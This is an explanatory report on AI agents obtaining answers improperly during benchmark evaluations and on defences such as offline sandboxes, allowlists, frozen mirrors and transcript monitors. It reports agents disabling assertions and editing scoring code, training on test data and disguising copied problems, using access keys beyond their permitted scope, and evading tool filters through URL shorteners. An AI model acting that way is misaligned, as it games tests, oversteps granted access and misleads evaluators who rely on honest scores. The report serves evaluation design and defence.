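# Network isolation and hidden test sets versus monitoring as defences against improper data access by AI agents

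## Improper data access in agent evaluations, and the two ways to defend against it

An agent evaluation is a test in which a language model works through a task with tools, such as a command line or a web browser, and software scores what it produces. Improper data access occurs when the agent obtains answers, test labels or other information that the evaluator did not intend it to have. The score then partly or wholly reflects access to that information instead of the agent's skill. The two broad defences are to block access to the answers by closing the network, removing answers from the task files and hiding the test set, or to leave access open and search the record of each run for violations.

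### A bug with a published fix

SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding benchmark, consists of 500 real bug fixes from twelve popular Python projects. According to Epoch AI, the agent receives, for each task, the code from before the fix was merged and the text of the issue that reported the bug. The agent's repair is then run against unit tests, small programs that check whether code behaves as it should.

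An agent asked to fix a bug in a public software project can look up the repair that the maintainers merged years ago instead of writing its own, because the project's current version contains the fix. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found OpenAI's o3 model looking up a fix this way in logs that it analysed in 2025. The model wrote that it would download the change from the code-hosting site GitHub for "a lesson", and fetched the latest version of the function it was supposed to fix.

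The agent here is o3 together with its tools. It issued a command, read the output and chose the next command. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's guide for outside evaluators, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), likewise defines an agent as using tools in a loop and deciding for itself how to do the task. The harness is the software that gives the agent its task, tools and limits, and scores the result. The agent's commands run in a sandbox, a confined computing environment, usually a container or a virtual machine.

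The guide's glossary gives two reasons for sandboxing: it reduces security risks and makes an evaluation easier to move between machines. The guide's debugging advice also lists careful sandboxing as one remedy for models that search for answers online or find solution files in the test environment. A sandbox built for the first two purposes does not necessarily prevent this, because it may protect the host computer from damage but still allow internet access. CAISI's sandbox allowed it so that agents could install the software packages their tasks required.

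The trajectory, or transcript, is the full log of reasoning, tool calls and outputs in one run. Anthropic distinguishes it from the outcome, which is the state of the environment when the run ends. A function copied from GitHub can be identical to one the agent worked out itself, and both will then pass the same tests, so only the trajectory shows whether the agent copied the function.

### Runtime contamination, memorised answers and grader gaming

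Runtime contamination occurs when an agent looks up the fix during the run. Hamin and Edelman, in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, call it solution contamination. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, call it search-time contamination when the agent searches the web, and they grade it by severity. In the mildest form, a search returns sites that host the benchmark or similar exam questions. In a worse form, the agent opens a page that contains the question, or the passage it was based on, but not the answer. In the worst form, the page contains both the question and the answer. In one of their examples, a search agent working on a medical question reached such a page on Chegg, a homework-help site, then dropped its line of reasoning and adopted the answer it had found.

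Training contamination is a different problem, in which the benchmark's questions or answers were in the text the model learned from, so the model can reproduce them without looking anything up. A benchmark published after a model's release cannot have been in that text, but CAISI points out that the agent may still find its answers online during the test. Conversely, an agent with no network connection can write out a fix it memorised. Network isolation does not prevent this, and the trajectory will show no lookup for a reviewer to catch. Keeping the questions private helps against both contamination and improper access.

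Hamin and Edelman distinguish both from grader gaming, in which a model exploits a flaw in the automatic scoring. In one of CAISI's logs, OpenAI's o4-mini had to fix a bug that made an assertion (a check built into the code) fail. It disabled the assertion instead, and the tests passed. It needed no outside information, so an offline sandbox would not have stopped it.

Grader gaming and improper data access can both happen within a single folder. According to NIST's *Background* to the CAISI analysis (NIST, the US standards institute, houses CAISI), METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, saw models modify scoring code and also gain access to the answers that the scorer used to check their work. Rewriting the scorer is grader gaming, while reading the answer stored next to it is improper data access, even if the agent changes nothing.

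### Whose intent counts

CAISI's definition of evaluation cheating covers all of this except memorised answers. Hamin and Edelman write that a model cheats when it exploits a gap between what a task is intended to measure and how the evaluator implemented it, and solves the task in a way that "subverts the validity of the measurement". The definition does not require that the model broke a written rule, or that it knew or should have known the evaluator would object. What o3 did would count even if its instructions never mentioned GitHub and it treated the download as ordinary diligence.

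The reason is that people read a benchmark score as a prediction about work outside the benchmark, where a programmer with an unfixed bug has no later version of the project to copy from. NIST adds that if some models use the loophole and others keep to the spirit of the task, the comparison unfairly penalises the latter.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) defines cheating somewhat differently. In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, cheating is an action outside the scope of the task, or one that the rules forbid, in pursuit of a shortcut that the task was not meant to permit. The two bodies agree that the label does not imply deceptive intent, but AISI's definition covers an action whether or not it succeeds. AISI's finding that every model it tested for this behaviour attempted to cheat can therefore include failed attempts, such as a fruitless search for a walkthrough,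 which reflect badly on the model but do not affect its score.

A definition that depends on the evaluator's intent works only if that intent is settled, which is less common than one might expect. In CAISI's version of CVE-Bench, agents exploit known software vulnerabilities. The old instructions barred agents from looking up "any additional information" about the vulnerability, but *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* acknowledges that CAISI's evaluators thought it perfectly reasonable to download the target's source code, as human researchers often do.

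A harder case comes from Poolside, a company that trains coding models. In *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, Adams, Patankar and Martin (2026) describe an agent working on a task about path tracing, a technique for rendering images. The agent searched for similar problems and found smallpt, a program on its author's website. Smallpt had inspired the task but was not its solution. Adams and colleagues do not dismiss this as cheating, because relating a new problem to solved ones is a large part of software engineering.

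CAISI's account of solution contamination includes a test that helps with such cases. Information counts as contamination only if it goes beyond both what the evaluator intended and what would be available in the real setting that the task imitates. Smallpt does not count, because any engineer could have found it, but a future bug fix can, because someone fixing the bug in real life could not read it. The test is less helpful when the answer has been published and a working professional would look for it.

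### Routes by which answers arrive

Six routes account for most of the documented cases:

- **The open web:** competition write-ups, exam-preparation sites and forums carry solutions to benchmark questions.
- **Code and dataset hosts:** GitHub has the repaired code, and Hugging Face hosts many benchmarks outright.
- **Package registries:** an installer such as pip can fetch a newer release with the fix in its source.
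- **Repository history:** git, the program that records a codebase's versions, may still hold changes made after the bug.
- **Leftover files:** solution files or configuration files inside the sandbox may contain the answer.
- **Readable test labels:** the answers for scoring may sit where the agent can open them.

An agent needs a network connection to reach the web, the hosts and the registries. Repository history, leftover files and test labels can already be inside the sandbox, so cutting the connection does not remove them. CAISI learned this from Cybench, a set of hacking challenges in which the agent must find a secret string. Agents found one of these strings in a task's configuration file, where somebody had included it by accident.

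An agent blocked from one source of answers may try another. After Poolside's engineers pruned the git history in their tasks, they found agents going to GitHub for the reference solution. After they blocked GitHub, agents tried web archives, package registries and Bitbucket, another code host. Not all of these attempts succeeded.

How many answers an agent can find depends heavily on the benchmark. On MedMCQA, an older collection of medical exam questions that many websites have copied, Wang and colleagues' agent retrieved the answers to nearly a quarter of the questions. On a medical subset of Humanity's Last Exam, a newer benchmark of expert-level questions, their detector found explicit answers for 3 of 149 questions.

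### Prevention, detection and the two errors

Prevention means blocking improper access before the run begins. The evaluator cuts off the network or restricts it to certain sites, deletes files that give the solution away, and stores the scoring data elsewhere. Detection leaves these routes open and uses a monitor to examine the agent's trajectory. The monitor may be a simple program, a second language model or a person. The evaluator can then count a flagged run as a failure, whatever its output. The guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends both prevention and detection, as in effect does CAISI.

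Prevention fails when the evaluator overlooks a route to the data, and detection fails when the monitor misses a violation. AISI says that, to the best of its knowledge, no model has cheated undetected in its published capability results. Its manual review of transcripts cannot support a stronger claim. Written rules in the task prompt serve both approaches by discouraging some lookups and giving a monitor something definite to enforce. When Poolside told a model especially prone to these shortcuts not to copy solutions from the web or from git, the behaviour became less frequent but did not stop.

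An evaluator choosing between these defences risks a score that is too high because the agent looked up answers, or too low because the evaluator removed legitimate tools that the agent would have in real use. CAISI's logs contain many examples of legitimate internet use. Agents most often went online to install software packages, and on security challenges they also consulted documentation and FactorDB, a database of factorised numbers that is useful for breaking weak encryption. CAISI warns that a test that rules out legitimate strategies may fail to measure what a model could do in a realistic setting.

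Both errors can affect a single result. Wang and colleagues ran Tongyi Deep Research, an open-source search agent, on the 149 questions from Humanity's Last Exam. It answered 15.4% correctly with web search off and 24.8% with it on, a difference of 14 questions. The detector found explicit leaks on 3 questions, which can explain at most 3 of those 14. It misses some leaks, though, and caught 83% of those that humans labelled on another benchmark. An evaluator who switched off search to stop the leaks would also have lost whatever part of the gain came from legitimate research.

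Some of the rest may be milder contamination. Wang and colleagues estimate that contamination inflated performance by up to 4% on this subset, but that figure is better read as a rough indication. Their method compares questions where the search returned benchmark-related sites with questions where it did not, and assumes that the two groups are equally hard. That assumption looks doubtful, because on two of their six benchmarks, MedQA and MedMCQA, the agent scored higher on the questions where no such site appeared. If contamination were the main difference between the groups, the agent should have scored lower on those questions.

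Whether it is worse for a score to be too high or too low depends on how the score is used. A company choosing a coding assistant will make a disappointing purchase if the score is inflated. A score that is too low may be more dangerous when a government wants to know whether a model could help an attacker, because it hides a real ability. For this reason, AISI deliberately left internet access on in a cyber evaluation, to match the conditions a capable human attacker would have. This choice also carried a risk, and AISI's security monitoring later flagged data leaving one of its testing systems through the Tor anonymity network.

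### Why research tasks are harder to close off

A depressed score is a particular problem in tests of AI research ability. A researcher who wants to improve an image classifier reads recent papers, installs libraries, downloads training data and perhaps starts from a model released by others. Without these, an agent has to work from memory, with methods no newer than its training data. The test may still measure something useful, such as programming skill, but it no longer measures research as people do it. For an agent whose main function is to search and synthesise sources, blocking web access removes the ability being tested. Wang and colleagues favour isolated sandboxes, but their aim is to keep agents away from benchmark material and answer keys, which is narrower than blocking the whole web.

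Answers are difficult to block because they are often on the same sites as legitimate material. A site that supplies the training images may also hold the labels for the test images. GitHub has both the reference fix and the source code of the libraries a project depends on, and Poolside did not want to discourage its agents from reading that source code. Parts of Poolside's test machinery also needed GitHub to install software.

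One task in Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line work, requires the agent to extract the moves from a video of someone playing the text adventure *Zork I*. The video is on YouTube, so the task needs a network connection. In a run that Adams and colleagues cite, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 used the connection to search for the solution on speedrun.com, where players post their fastest games.

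## Deciding what outside access a research task needs

Many research tasks need finer control than turning internet access on or off, because the same sites often hold both answers and legitimate materials. Before choosing a defence, an evaluator can write an access specification that lists the resources the agent may reach, what each one is for, and what else the agent could get from it. The evaluator can then block some resources and monitor the use of others.

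### Writing the specification

The specification starts with the ability that the score should stand for. A score for fixing new bugs should come from an agent that has the project's code and libraries but not its later versions, while a score for machine-learning research should come from an agent that can look for papers and data. The evaluator then lists what a person doing the work would use, and checks whether each item also gives access to the answer. If the agent has to train a small language model to do well on a public benchmark, the list might look like this:

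| Resource | Use in the work | What else the agent could get |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset host | Training examples | The benchmark's test questions and answers |
| Model host | The untrained starting model | A finished model that already does well |
| Web search | Training methods | Copies of the benchmark |
| Package registry | Training libraries | Test questions bundled with evaluation tools |
| Paid access to a stronger model | Grading open-ended answers | Training examples written by that model |

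The same resource can be riskier in one task than in another. The package registry is a minor risk here but a serious one in a bug-fixing task, because a newer release may contain the fix.

If no one writes down what access a test allows, evaluators may run different tests without noticing. CAISI ran SWE-bench Verified with internet access while other evaluators ran it without. The benchmark's documentation gave no clear preferred configuration, and CAISI discovered the difference by reading transcripts the others had posted. It now asks benchmark developers to document which tools and connections an agent should have and which rules belong in the prompt.

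### CAISI's access policies and prompt rules

CAISI found in its logs that agents used the internet mostly to install packages, and it based its policies on this. It decided to run coding evaluations fully offline. In cyber evaluations, it allows package installation and uses an allowlist, which is a list of the only network destinations the agent may reach. CAISI reasons that the risk of cheating outweighs the value of access for tasks that can be solved without the internet, but that full access may be necessary for other tasks, or may be the most realistic way to measure the most a model can do.

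Past logs are an imperfect guide to future needs, because a more capable agent may find legitimate uses for sites that earlier agents ignored. CAISI plans to keep monitoring which connections agents attempt. It can do this even when agents are offline, because failed requests still appear in the transcript.

CAISI also rewrote its prompts. The old CVE-Bench prompt restricted the agent to "the information, files, and machine instances provided to you" and warned that it would fail if it looked up public exploits or additional vulnerability details. This restriction was too broad because it ruled out downloading the target's source code, and the warning was too vague for an agent to tell whether source code counted as a vulnerability detail. An agent that read the prompt strictly would have less information to work with than one that read it loosely, so their scores would partly reflect how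 they interpreted the prompt.

The new rule lets the agent download and inspect the source code but forbids using any tool to look up further information about the vulnerability, such as detailed analyses or exploit code. CAISI added a second rule requiring the agent to cause the specified outcome by exploiting the named vulnerability, so an agent that brings the server down with a generic denial-of-service attack fails. CAISI's Cybench prompt had also lacked a rule against searching for the secret strings or for walkthroughs.

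CAISI advises evaluators to state every rule they intend to enforce, and no others, in labelled blocks that contain no hints. Clearer rules reduced false alarms in CAISI's transcript review, but they do not guarantee that agents will obey.

### PostTrainBench: open internet and a rule against test data

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gives agents unrestricted internet access. It tests whether an agent can carry out post-training, the stage at which developers turn a base model, which only continues text, into a useful assistant. In each run, the agent receives one base model, one target benchmark and ten hours on a single H100, a data-centre graphics processor. It gets no starter code, training data or recommended settings.

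The four base models are Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen3-4B, SmolLM3-3B and Gemma-3-4B, and the largest have about four billion parameters. The seven targets are AIME 2025 and GSM8K (mathematics), GPQA (graduate-level science), HumanEval (writing Python functions), BFCL (calling software functions correctly), a creative-writing portion of ArenaHard, and an easier version of HealthBench (medical conversations). Rank and colleagues ran the leading agents three times on each of the 28 combinations of model and target.

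The agent can run an evaluation script at any time to check its model's performance on the target benchmark. It may not train on the benchmark's test questions or answers, change the evaluation script, or fine-tune any model other than the assigned one. After the run, a judge built on GPT-5.1 Codex inspects the agent's code for forbidden data and models. If it finds either, the run gets the score of the untrained base model. This penalty only removes the gain from cheating, so an agent whose honest attempts have all failed has little to lose by cheating.

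The overall score is a weighted average in which benchmark *i* has a weight proportional to 1/(*s*ᵢ,instruct − *s*ᵢ,base). Here *s*ᵢ,instruct is the score of the developers' official instruction-tuned models, and *s*ᵢ,base is the score of the base models. Benchmarks therefore count for more when professional post-training improves scores less. The base models score 7.5% and the official models 51.1%. Claude Opus 4.6 led the agents with 23.2%, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro with 21.6% and GPT-5.2 with 21.4%. In the later conference version of *PostTrainBench*, the best agent reached 27.9%.

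Two facts qualify the claim on Epoch AI's *PostTrainBench* page that the final score reflects "broad post-training competence". First, the base models reach 18.1% without any training if the prompt includes a few worked examples, because they often know an answer but give it in the wrong format. Rank and colleagues therefore expect the improvement from 7.5% to around 30% to be relatively easy. Second, each agent trains a model for one benchmark at a time, whereas the official models have to be good at many things. This helps explain how GPT-5.1 Codex Max raised Gemma-3-4B to 89% on BFCL when Google's own version scores 67%.

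### How agents broke the PostTrainBench rules

Rank and colleagues report 23 contamination flags across five of the agents they added in a later round of testing. Opus 4.6 received 12 of these in 84 runs, GPT-5.3 Codex had one substantive flag, and Gemini 3.1 Pro had none. The researchers give no separate totals for the others, but Kimi K2.5 broke the rules on four benchmarks and MiniMax M2.5 did so on GPQA and BFCL.

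Eight of Opus 4.6's 12 flags were on HumanEval. Each benchmark accounts for 12 of the 84 runs, so the judge flagged about two-thirds of Opus 4.6's HumanEval runs, assuming no run drew two flags. Most of the runs behind its reported HumanEval score of 24.7% would therefore have received the base-model score, so the reported figure is a poor guide to how well Opus 4.6 can train a coding model. Disqualifying runs prevents an inflated result, but the evaluator still doesn't get the measurement they wanted.

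The most common violation was to load the test set and train on it. MiniMax M2.5 loaded all 448 GPQA questions, repeated them ten times, and wrote in a code comment that the purpose was to overfit to GPQA. Several agents loaded BFCL from Hugging Face, where the subset labelled "train" actually contains the evaluation data. GPT-5.1 Codex Max, from the earlier round of testing, often made this mistake. In a set of 12 BFCL runs, it did so with three of the four base models. Its 89% result comes from the same benchmark, so it is valid only if the judge was right to clear that run. An evaluator could have removed much of the confusion by naming the forbidden dataset in the prompt.

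Some agents copied test problems into their own scripts and presented them as synthetic examples. Opus 4.6 labelled one group of prompts as exact BFCL samples with correct answers. In another run it added the suffix "_custom" to the names of copied functions but kept the logic and the test cases. Rank and colleagues interpret the renaming as an attempt to obscure the copying.

Other contamination was less direct. Opus 4.6 used a public dataset, CodeFeedback-Filtered-Instruction, that includes problems derived from HumanEval. It also identified, by sample number, the BFCL questions its model had failed and generated training data to target them. Kimi K2.5 read the HealthBench evaluation files to extract their themes and grading criteria, then wrote training data to match.

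Rank and colleagues count these last two cases as contamination, but their rules do not clearly forbid them. Agents may run the evaluation script, and the judge's instructions allow them to view test questions as long as they do not train on them. *LLM Agents for Automated Post-Training via Structured Recipe Optimization* (2026) has a more explicit rule for similar experiments. It reserves questions, answers, solutions, grading criteria and any transformations of them for evaluation. Agents may not train on this material, use it to diagnose failures, or include it in prompts that generate new examples.

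The remaining violations did not involve test data:

- Kimi K2.5 submitted the official instruction-tuned Qwen3-1.7B as its own work after its training attempts had produced what it called "garbage output".
- GPT-5.1 Codex Max used an OpenAI access key, which it had only for the evaluation script, to generate training examples. About two and a half hours into the run it had noted that this was forbidden. It did it anyway at around hour seven, probably because the restriction had dropped out of its working context.
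- Gemini 3 Pro changed a model's configuration so that the evaluation script would apply a different chat template, the fixed formatting around each message. It disclosed this in its final message.
- In early trials with simpler prompts, a Codex agent edited the evaluation software to inflate its score, and Claude downloaded an instruction-tuned model instead of training the base model.

Rank and colleagues responded to the early failures by tightening the prompt and adding the judge. *BAITBENCH* (2026) reports a few reruns with Opus 4.6 under looser and higher-pressure prompts. In one unconstrained run, the agent trained on the test set, and in another it inspected the test set and changed its training data accordingly.

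### What an offline version could no longer measure

Cutting the network connection would have stopped Kimi K2.5 from downloading a finished model and GPT-5.1 Codex Max from calling OpenAI. It would not have stopped Gemini 3 Pro from changing the configuration, or Opus 4.6 from writing out HumanEval problems that it remembered. The agents might also still have had access to the test data, because an evaluation script that runs inside the sandbox needs the questions there.

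Network isolation would have removed a large part of the task. In one run that Rank and colleagues describe, Claude Opus 4.5 had to train Gemma-3-4B for HumanEval. It searched the web for a dataset of programming exercises and wrote a filter that removed examples containing any of more than 70 HumanEval function names. Its first training job, on 203,178 examples, ran out of time, so the agent cut the set to 20,000. When the trained model failed to load, the agent worked out that a configuration file was missing and downloaded it. The model's score rose from 0% to 28.7%, and then to 37.3% after a second round with 30,000 examples.

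An offline agent could still have written the training code, managed its time and diagnosed the loading error. It could not have found the dataset or had any reason to filter it. Without a local copy of the missing file, it might also have failed for a reason unrelated to its ability.

The agents also put much of their effort into finding and preparing data. Every agent relied mainly on supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from example answers, and then refined its data and settings over several versions of the script. Much of this variation would disappear if the evaluator gave every agent the same dataset, and if it supplied none, the agents would have to write their own examples. Opus 4.5 sometimes did this even with web access, inventing patients' questions and answers for HealthBench. Such examples can teach a model the right format, but they are limited by what the agent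 already knows.

How many points the agents would lose without internet access is unknown. Rank and colleagues varied the time limit, reasoning effort, model size and agent software, but not internet access. The closest figure is the 9.4 percentage points that Wang and colleagues' search agent lost on exam questions without web search, but some of those points had come from leaked answers, and looking up facts for an exam question differs from choosing data for a training run.

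### 1GC-7RC: a task with everything supplied

A closed design is easier to justify when the evaluator wants to know what the agent can do with its own knowledge. *1GC-7RC* (Kampa, Deuser and colleagues, 2026) sets seven machine-learning tasks for this purpose, including image classification, forecasting from hourly sensor data and predicting which molecules inhibit HIV. The agent receives the dataset, a locked script for data preparation and evaluation, and a simple training script to improve. It has 40 to 120 minutes on one graphics card, and it may not go online, install packages or use pretrained weights (the learned parameters of an existing model).

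Image segmentation, in which the model labels every pixel, is the one exception. Kampa and colleagues judged that nobody could train a competitive segmentation model from scratch in 80 minutes, so they placed two pretrained models in the agent's folder. The agent can therefore use the models without access to the site that hosts them.

The short time limits also make isolation less of a handicap for the agent. An agent with ten hours could use papers, but one with 40 minutes to train a small model on Shakespeare has little time to read them.

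The results suggest that this design measures recall and judgement more than research in the wider sense. Claude Opus 4.7 did best, with an average improvement of 30.2% over the supplied scripts, and Qwen 3.6+ came last with 18.8%. On five of the seven tasks, a single detail of the training or prediction method decided which agent won. In segmentation, Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged its model's predictions over the original image and flipped copies. An agent with a search engine might have looked up this known technique, so allowing network access could narrow the differences that 1GC-7RC is meant to reveal.

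Kampa and colleagues ban internet use, as an isolated test would, but they enforce the ban by monitoring. They state the ban in the prompt, then check the logs, files and record of tool calls after each run and disqualify violators. They do not describe a network block or report how many times agents tried to go online across the 245 runs.

### ResearchGym: a researcher's resources without the published solution

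Between these two designs, an evaluator can allow access to most of the web but block the parts that contain the solution. *ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) turns each of five papers from leading 2025 machine-learning conferences into a task. Each task keeps the paper's datasets, evaluation scripts and baseline methods (the older methods that the new one was meant to beat) but leaves out the new method. The agent has to invent a method that beats the baselines, and the withheld method shows what human researchers achieved.

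The agent gets the resources a researcher would have: models from Hugging Face, datasets from Kaggle, Semantic Scholar for following citations and downloading papers, and general web search. Garikaparthi and colleagues limit web search to material from before October 2024 and block 160 addresses connected with the five papers, including GitHub pages, conference proceedings, preprint sites and their mirrors, and project pages.

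The date limit has an advantage over closing the web because it puts the agent in roughly the same position as the original authors, able to read earlier work but not the paper itself. It is not sufficient alone because papers often circulate as preprints months before a conference, which is one reason to block specific addresses as well. A filter on the search engine also does not cover the agent's other connections, so a citation service that offers downloads needs its own limit.

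Garikaparthi and colleagues add a second defence, an inspection agent that reads the logs, the history of file changes and the modified files after the run. It looks for altered scoring code, leaked test data or suspiciously perfect results. They tested the agent during development by planting known forms of cheating.

In early trials by Garikaparthi and colleagues, an agent running in Claude Code could not generate the data it needed, so it searched the disk, found folders left by five earlier runs, and copied precomputed results from one of them. The researchers fixed the problem for all final runs by isolating the workspaces. An access specification therefore has to cover the local disk as well as the network.

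Wide access did not produce good results. An agent based on GPT-5 beat the strongest baseline in one of 15 runs and completed 26.5% of the sub-tasks on average. The prompt strongly encouraged agents to search the literature, but they rarely did. They usually settled early on an approach close to the baselines in the supplied code and then tried variations on it. One task was about teaching a model new categories without losing old ones, and in more than 20 runs on it, every method followed the same template.

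Garikaparthi and colleagues also gave the GPT-5 agent a short description of each withheld method's central idea. This is more than an honest search should find, so the results give some indication of what the agent could gain from better information. On a task about splitting materials-science text into units for a language model, the agent reached 83% of the human score with the hint, compared with 49% in the best of three ordinary runs. On a reinforcement-learning task, it reached about 2% with the hint, compared with 34% without it, because its data generator never produced any data. None of the hinted results they describe in detail beat the baseline on the main sub-task.

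They conclude that the agent had more trouble implementing ideas than finding them. The evidence is thin, since it covers only one model and few runs per task. If the conclusion holds, blocking web access would have reduced this agent's performance only slightly on these tasks, but it would do more harm to the performance of an agent that can implement what it reads.

### Mirrors, supplied papers and frozen copies of the web

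Other designs replace a live connection with a copy that the evaluator controls. A package mirror, for example, is a local copy of a registry such as PyPI, the main source of Python packages. If the task is to fix a bug, the evaluator can freeze the mirror at the date of the bug, so that the agent can install the libraries it needs but not a later release that contains the fix. For a model-training task, the evaluator would also have to remove packages that include the test questions.

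Supplying papers and datasets in a folder gives tighter control, but the selection can be a hint. An agent given ten relevant papers no longer has to work out which ideas are relevant, and that may be one of the harder parts of the research. The evaluator can restore some of the difficulty by adding plausible but unhelpful papers.

A frozen copy of the web consists of saved pages and a search tool that covers only those pages. The evaluator can scan the pages for benchmark questions and delete matches before any agent runs, and every agent then searches the same material. Date-limited live search offers neither benefit, and it can also let in new text that an owner has added to an old page. However, a frozen copy may lack a useful source that an agent looks for, so the test may penalise unusual but legitimate research. The evaluator can reduce this risk by first running a few agents on the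 open web and saving the legitimate pages they visit, much as CAISI used its logs to decide which connections to allow.

An evaluator can also treat the live web as part of the test and accept the leaks. Terminal-Bench still allows open internet access in its public benchmark, although its *Leaderboard integrity update* reports that agents most often exploit the benchmark by finding solutions online. The team plans to run a judge on every passing attempt and publish its code, so that developers can check their runs before submission and challenge the judge's findings afterwards.

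## Closing the network: offline sandboxes, allowlists and blocklists

After deciding what a task needs, an evaluator can restrict network access to match. An offline sandbox has no connection to the internet. An allowlist permits access only to listed sites, while a blocklist permits access to everything else, so only the allowlist blocks a site that nobody thought of.

### Restrictions in the prompt, the tools and the network

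An evaluator can state a restriction in the prompt, build it into the agent's tools or impose it on the network. A rule in the prompt works only if the agent obeys it. A rule in a tool, such as a search function that drops results from Hugging Face, applies only to requests made through that tool. If the agent also has a command line, it can download the same page with an ordinary program, bypassing the filter.

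According to The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards* (October 2026), Claude models also evaded limits in their internet tools by using URL-shortening services, which replace a web address with a short alias. A filter that only checks the requested address against a list would not detect the address behind the alias.

A firewall outside the sandbox applies to every program inside it, whatever the agent intends. Eric Brandwine, an engineer at Amazon, made this argument to SC Media, saying that security boundaries must sit "at the infrastructure level, outside the agent's reasoning".

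Some companies sell search agents as a service, in which the evaluator sends a question and the company's own servers do the searching. The evaluator's firewall can't block these searches because only the traffic to and from the company passes through it, so the evaluator has to rely on whatever filters the company offers.

### Offline sandboxes

An agent working in an offline sandbox can still use a language model that runs on its developer's servers, because the harness sits outside the sandbox. The harness receives the model's next command, runs it inside the sandbox and returns the output, so nothing inside the sandbox needs a network connection.

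Some agent software runs inside the sandbox instead and has to contact the model from there. For cybersecurity evaluations, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) recommends allowing only this connection and keeping the access keys outside the sandbox. An agent that can read a key may use it for something else, as GPT-5.1 Codex Max did in PostTrainBench. The evaluator also has to turn off any built-in web search offered by the model's developer, because it runs on the developer's servers, outside the sandbox's firewall.

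The evaluator must put everything the task needs into the sandbox beforehand, including libraries, datasets, documentation and any model weights. The evaluator can check for gaps by running the reference solution with the network off. If it fails because a library is missing, agents will fail for the same reason, and their scores will understate their ability. Passing the check doesn't prove that the sandbox is complete, because an agent may choose an approach that needs a different library. The evaluator can also review package requests in earlier transcripts to help decide what else to install.

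An agent without network access can still read answers already on the disk, and preinstalled packages can add to them. For example, the task may be to fix a bug in a library, and the evaluator may install the other software without specifying versions. One of those packages may depend on the same library and install its latest release, which contains the fix. The agent can then read the fixed code offline. Pinning every package to an exact version prevents this if the chosen versions predate the fix.

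### Allowlists and package mirrors

An allowlist usually works by blocking all outgoing traffic except through an intermediary server called a proxy. When the agent runs a package installer, the proxy checks the destination against the list and forwards or refuses the request. CAISI uses an allowlist for its cyber evaluations and cites Inspect, an evaluation framework, as one tool that lets evaluators specify the permitted domains.

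Filtering by domain is coarse. Most web traffic is encrypted, so a simple proxy can detect that the agent is contacting GitHub but not which page it is requesting. If the evaluator allows GitHub so that the agent can read one library's source code, the agent can also reach the repository that contains the fix. The evaluator can have the proxy decrypt the traffic and check full addresses, or copy the necessary files to a separate server and leave GitHub off the allowlist.

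A package registry has the same problem because it keeps old and new releases side by side. A mirror frozen at the date of the bug avoids this, but somebody has to predict which packages agents will need.

A caching proxy requires less preparation. It fetches a package from the public registry when an agent first asks for it, then keeps a copy for later. New releases still get through unless the evaluator filters them by version or date. The proxy also needs its own internet connection, so a single flaw in its software could give the agent access to the open web.

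### Blocklists and the Scale AI study

Evaluators use blocklists when the task depends on open-ended research and nobody can list the useful sites in advance. The blocklist has to cover search results as well as page visits, because a search result's snippet may show the answer.

*Search-Time Data Contamination* (Han, Mankikar and colleagues, 2025) is an early study of how often leaked answers reach agents on an open web. The researchers, at the data company Scale AI, tested three Perplexity search agents: Sonar Pro, Sonar Reasoning Pro and Sonar Deep Research. Perplexity let them block sites, allow only chosen sites and filter pages by date. They used the 2,500 questions of Humanity's Last Exam, the 4,326 short factual questions of SimpleQA, and GPQA's 448 science questions, each asked four times.

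On Humanity's Last Exam, each agent retrieved an apparent copy of the benchmark from Hugging Face on about 3.4% of the questions. The rate was about 1% on SimpleQA and between 1.9% and 4.2% on GPQA. In one log, Sonar Deep Research worked out a wrong answer, then found the official answer in a copy that a third party had uploaded and gave that instead.

These rates are approximate because the detector checked only web addresses. For Humanity's Last Exam, it flagged any Hugging Face address containing the letters "hle", so a dataset with "athletes" in its address would have counted. The published code is also case-sensitive and would miss an address with "HLE" in capitals. More importantly, the detector ignored every site except Hugging Face, so the true rate of leakage was probably higher.

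The rate also depends on the search tool. Han and colleagues tested agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI too, and these almost never retrieved a Hugging Face link. They suspect that those companies' search tools could not read the site's dataset previews. They ran the Perplexity tests in May and June 2025, and better search tools since then may have removed this accidental protection.

Sonar Deep Research scored over 20% higher on the Humanity's Last Exam questions for which it had retrieved a copy than on the rest, and Sonar Pro scored over 10% higher. Those questions might have been easier, so Han and colleagues reran them with Hugging Face blocked, and accuracy fell by about 15%. They had selected the questions by what the agent retrieved, regardless of whether it answered correctly, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole drop.

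A drop of 15 percentage points on 3.4% of the questions would change the overall score on Humanity's Last Exam by only about half a point. Han and colleagues argue that small differences can decide rankings on such a hard benchmark, and mention that OpenAI's o3 led o4-mini by only 2.2%. Half a point would not have closed that gap, but it could change the ranking of models with closer scores.

### What the five search conditions isolate

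Han and colleagues then ran all three benchmarks under five search conditions:

| Condition | What the agent could search | What the result helps to isolate |
|---|---|---|
| Default | The whole web | The starting point for comparison |
| No search | Nothing | What the agent can answer from memory and reasoning |
| Hugging Face blocked | Every other site | How much the score depends on that site |
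| Only Hugging Face | That site alone | The most that the site could contribute |
| Date cutoff | Pages from before the benchmark's release | How much later pages contribute, including copies of the benchmark |

With search, Sonar Deep Research's score roughly tripled on Humanity's Last Exam and more than doubled on SimpleQA. Blocking Hugging Face removed only a small part of these gains. The rest came from other sites, but the comparison cannot show how much was legitimate research and how much came from leaks. GPQA scores hardly changed between conditions, which suggests that the agents could answer most of those questions without looking anything up.

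With the date cutoff, scores on Humanity's Last Exam and SimpleQA fell below the default but stayed well above those without search. Han and colleagues take the drop as a sign that later pages, such as copies and discussions of the benchmark, had helped the agents. This is plausible for SimpleQA, whose developers say every question can be answered with knowledge from before the end of 2023. But a later page can also explain an old fact better, and an agent that uses it for that reason is not cheating.

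The filter adds to the uncertainty. It relies on the page dates Perplexity records, so an undated copy of the benchmark may still get through. Perplexity also warned that the results may leave out some older pages, so part of the drop may have come from losing legitimate sources.

### Why a blocklist cannot be complete

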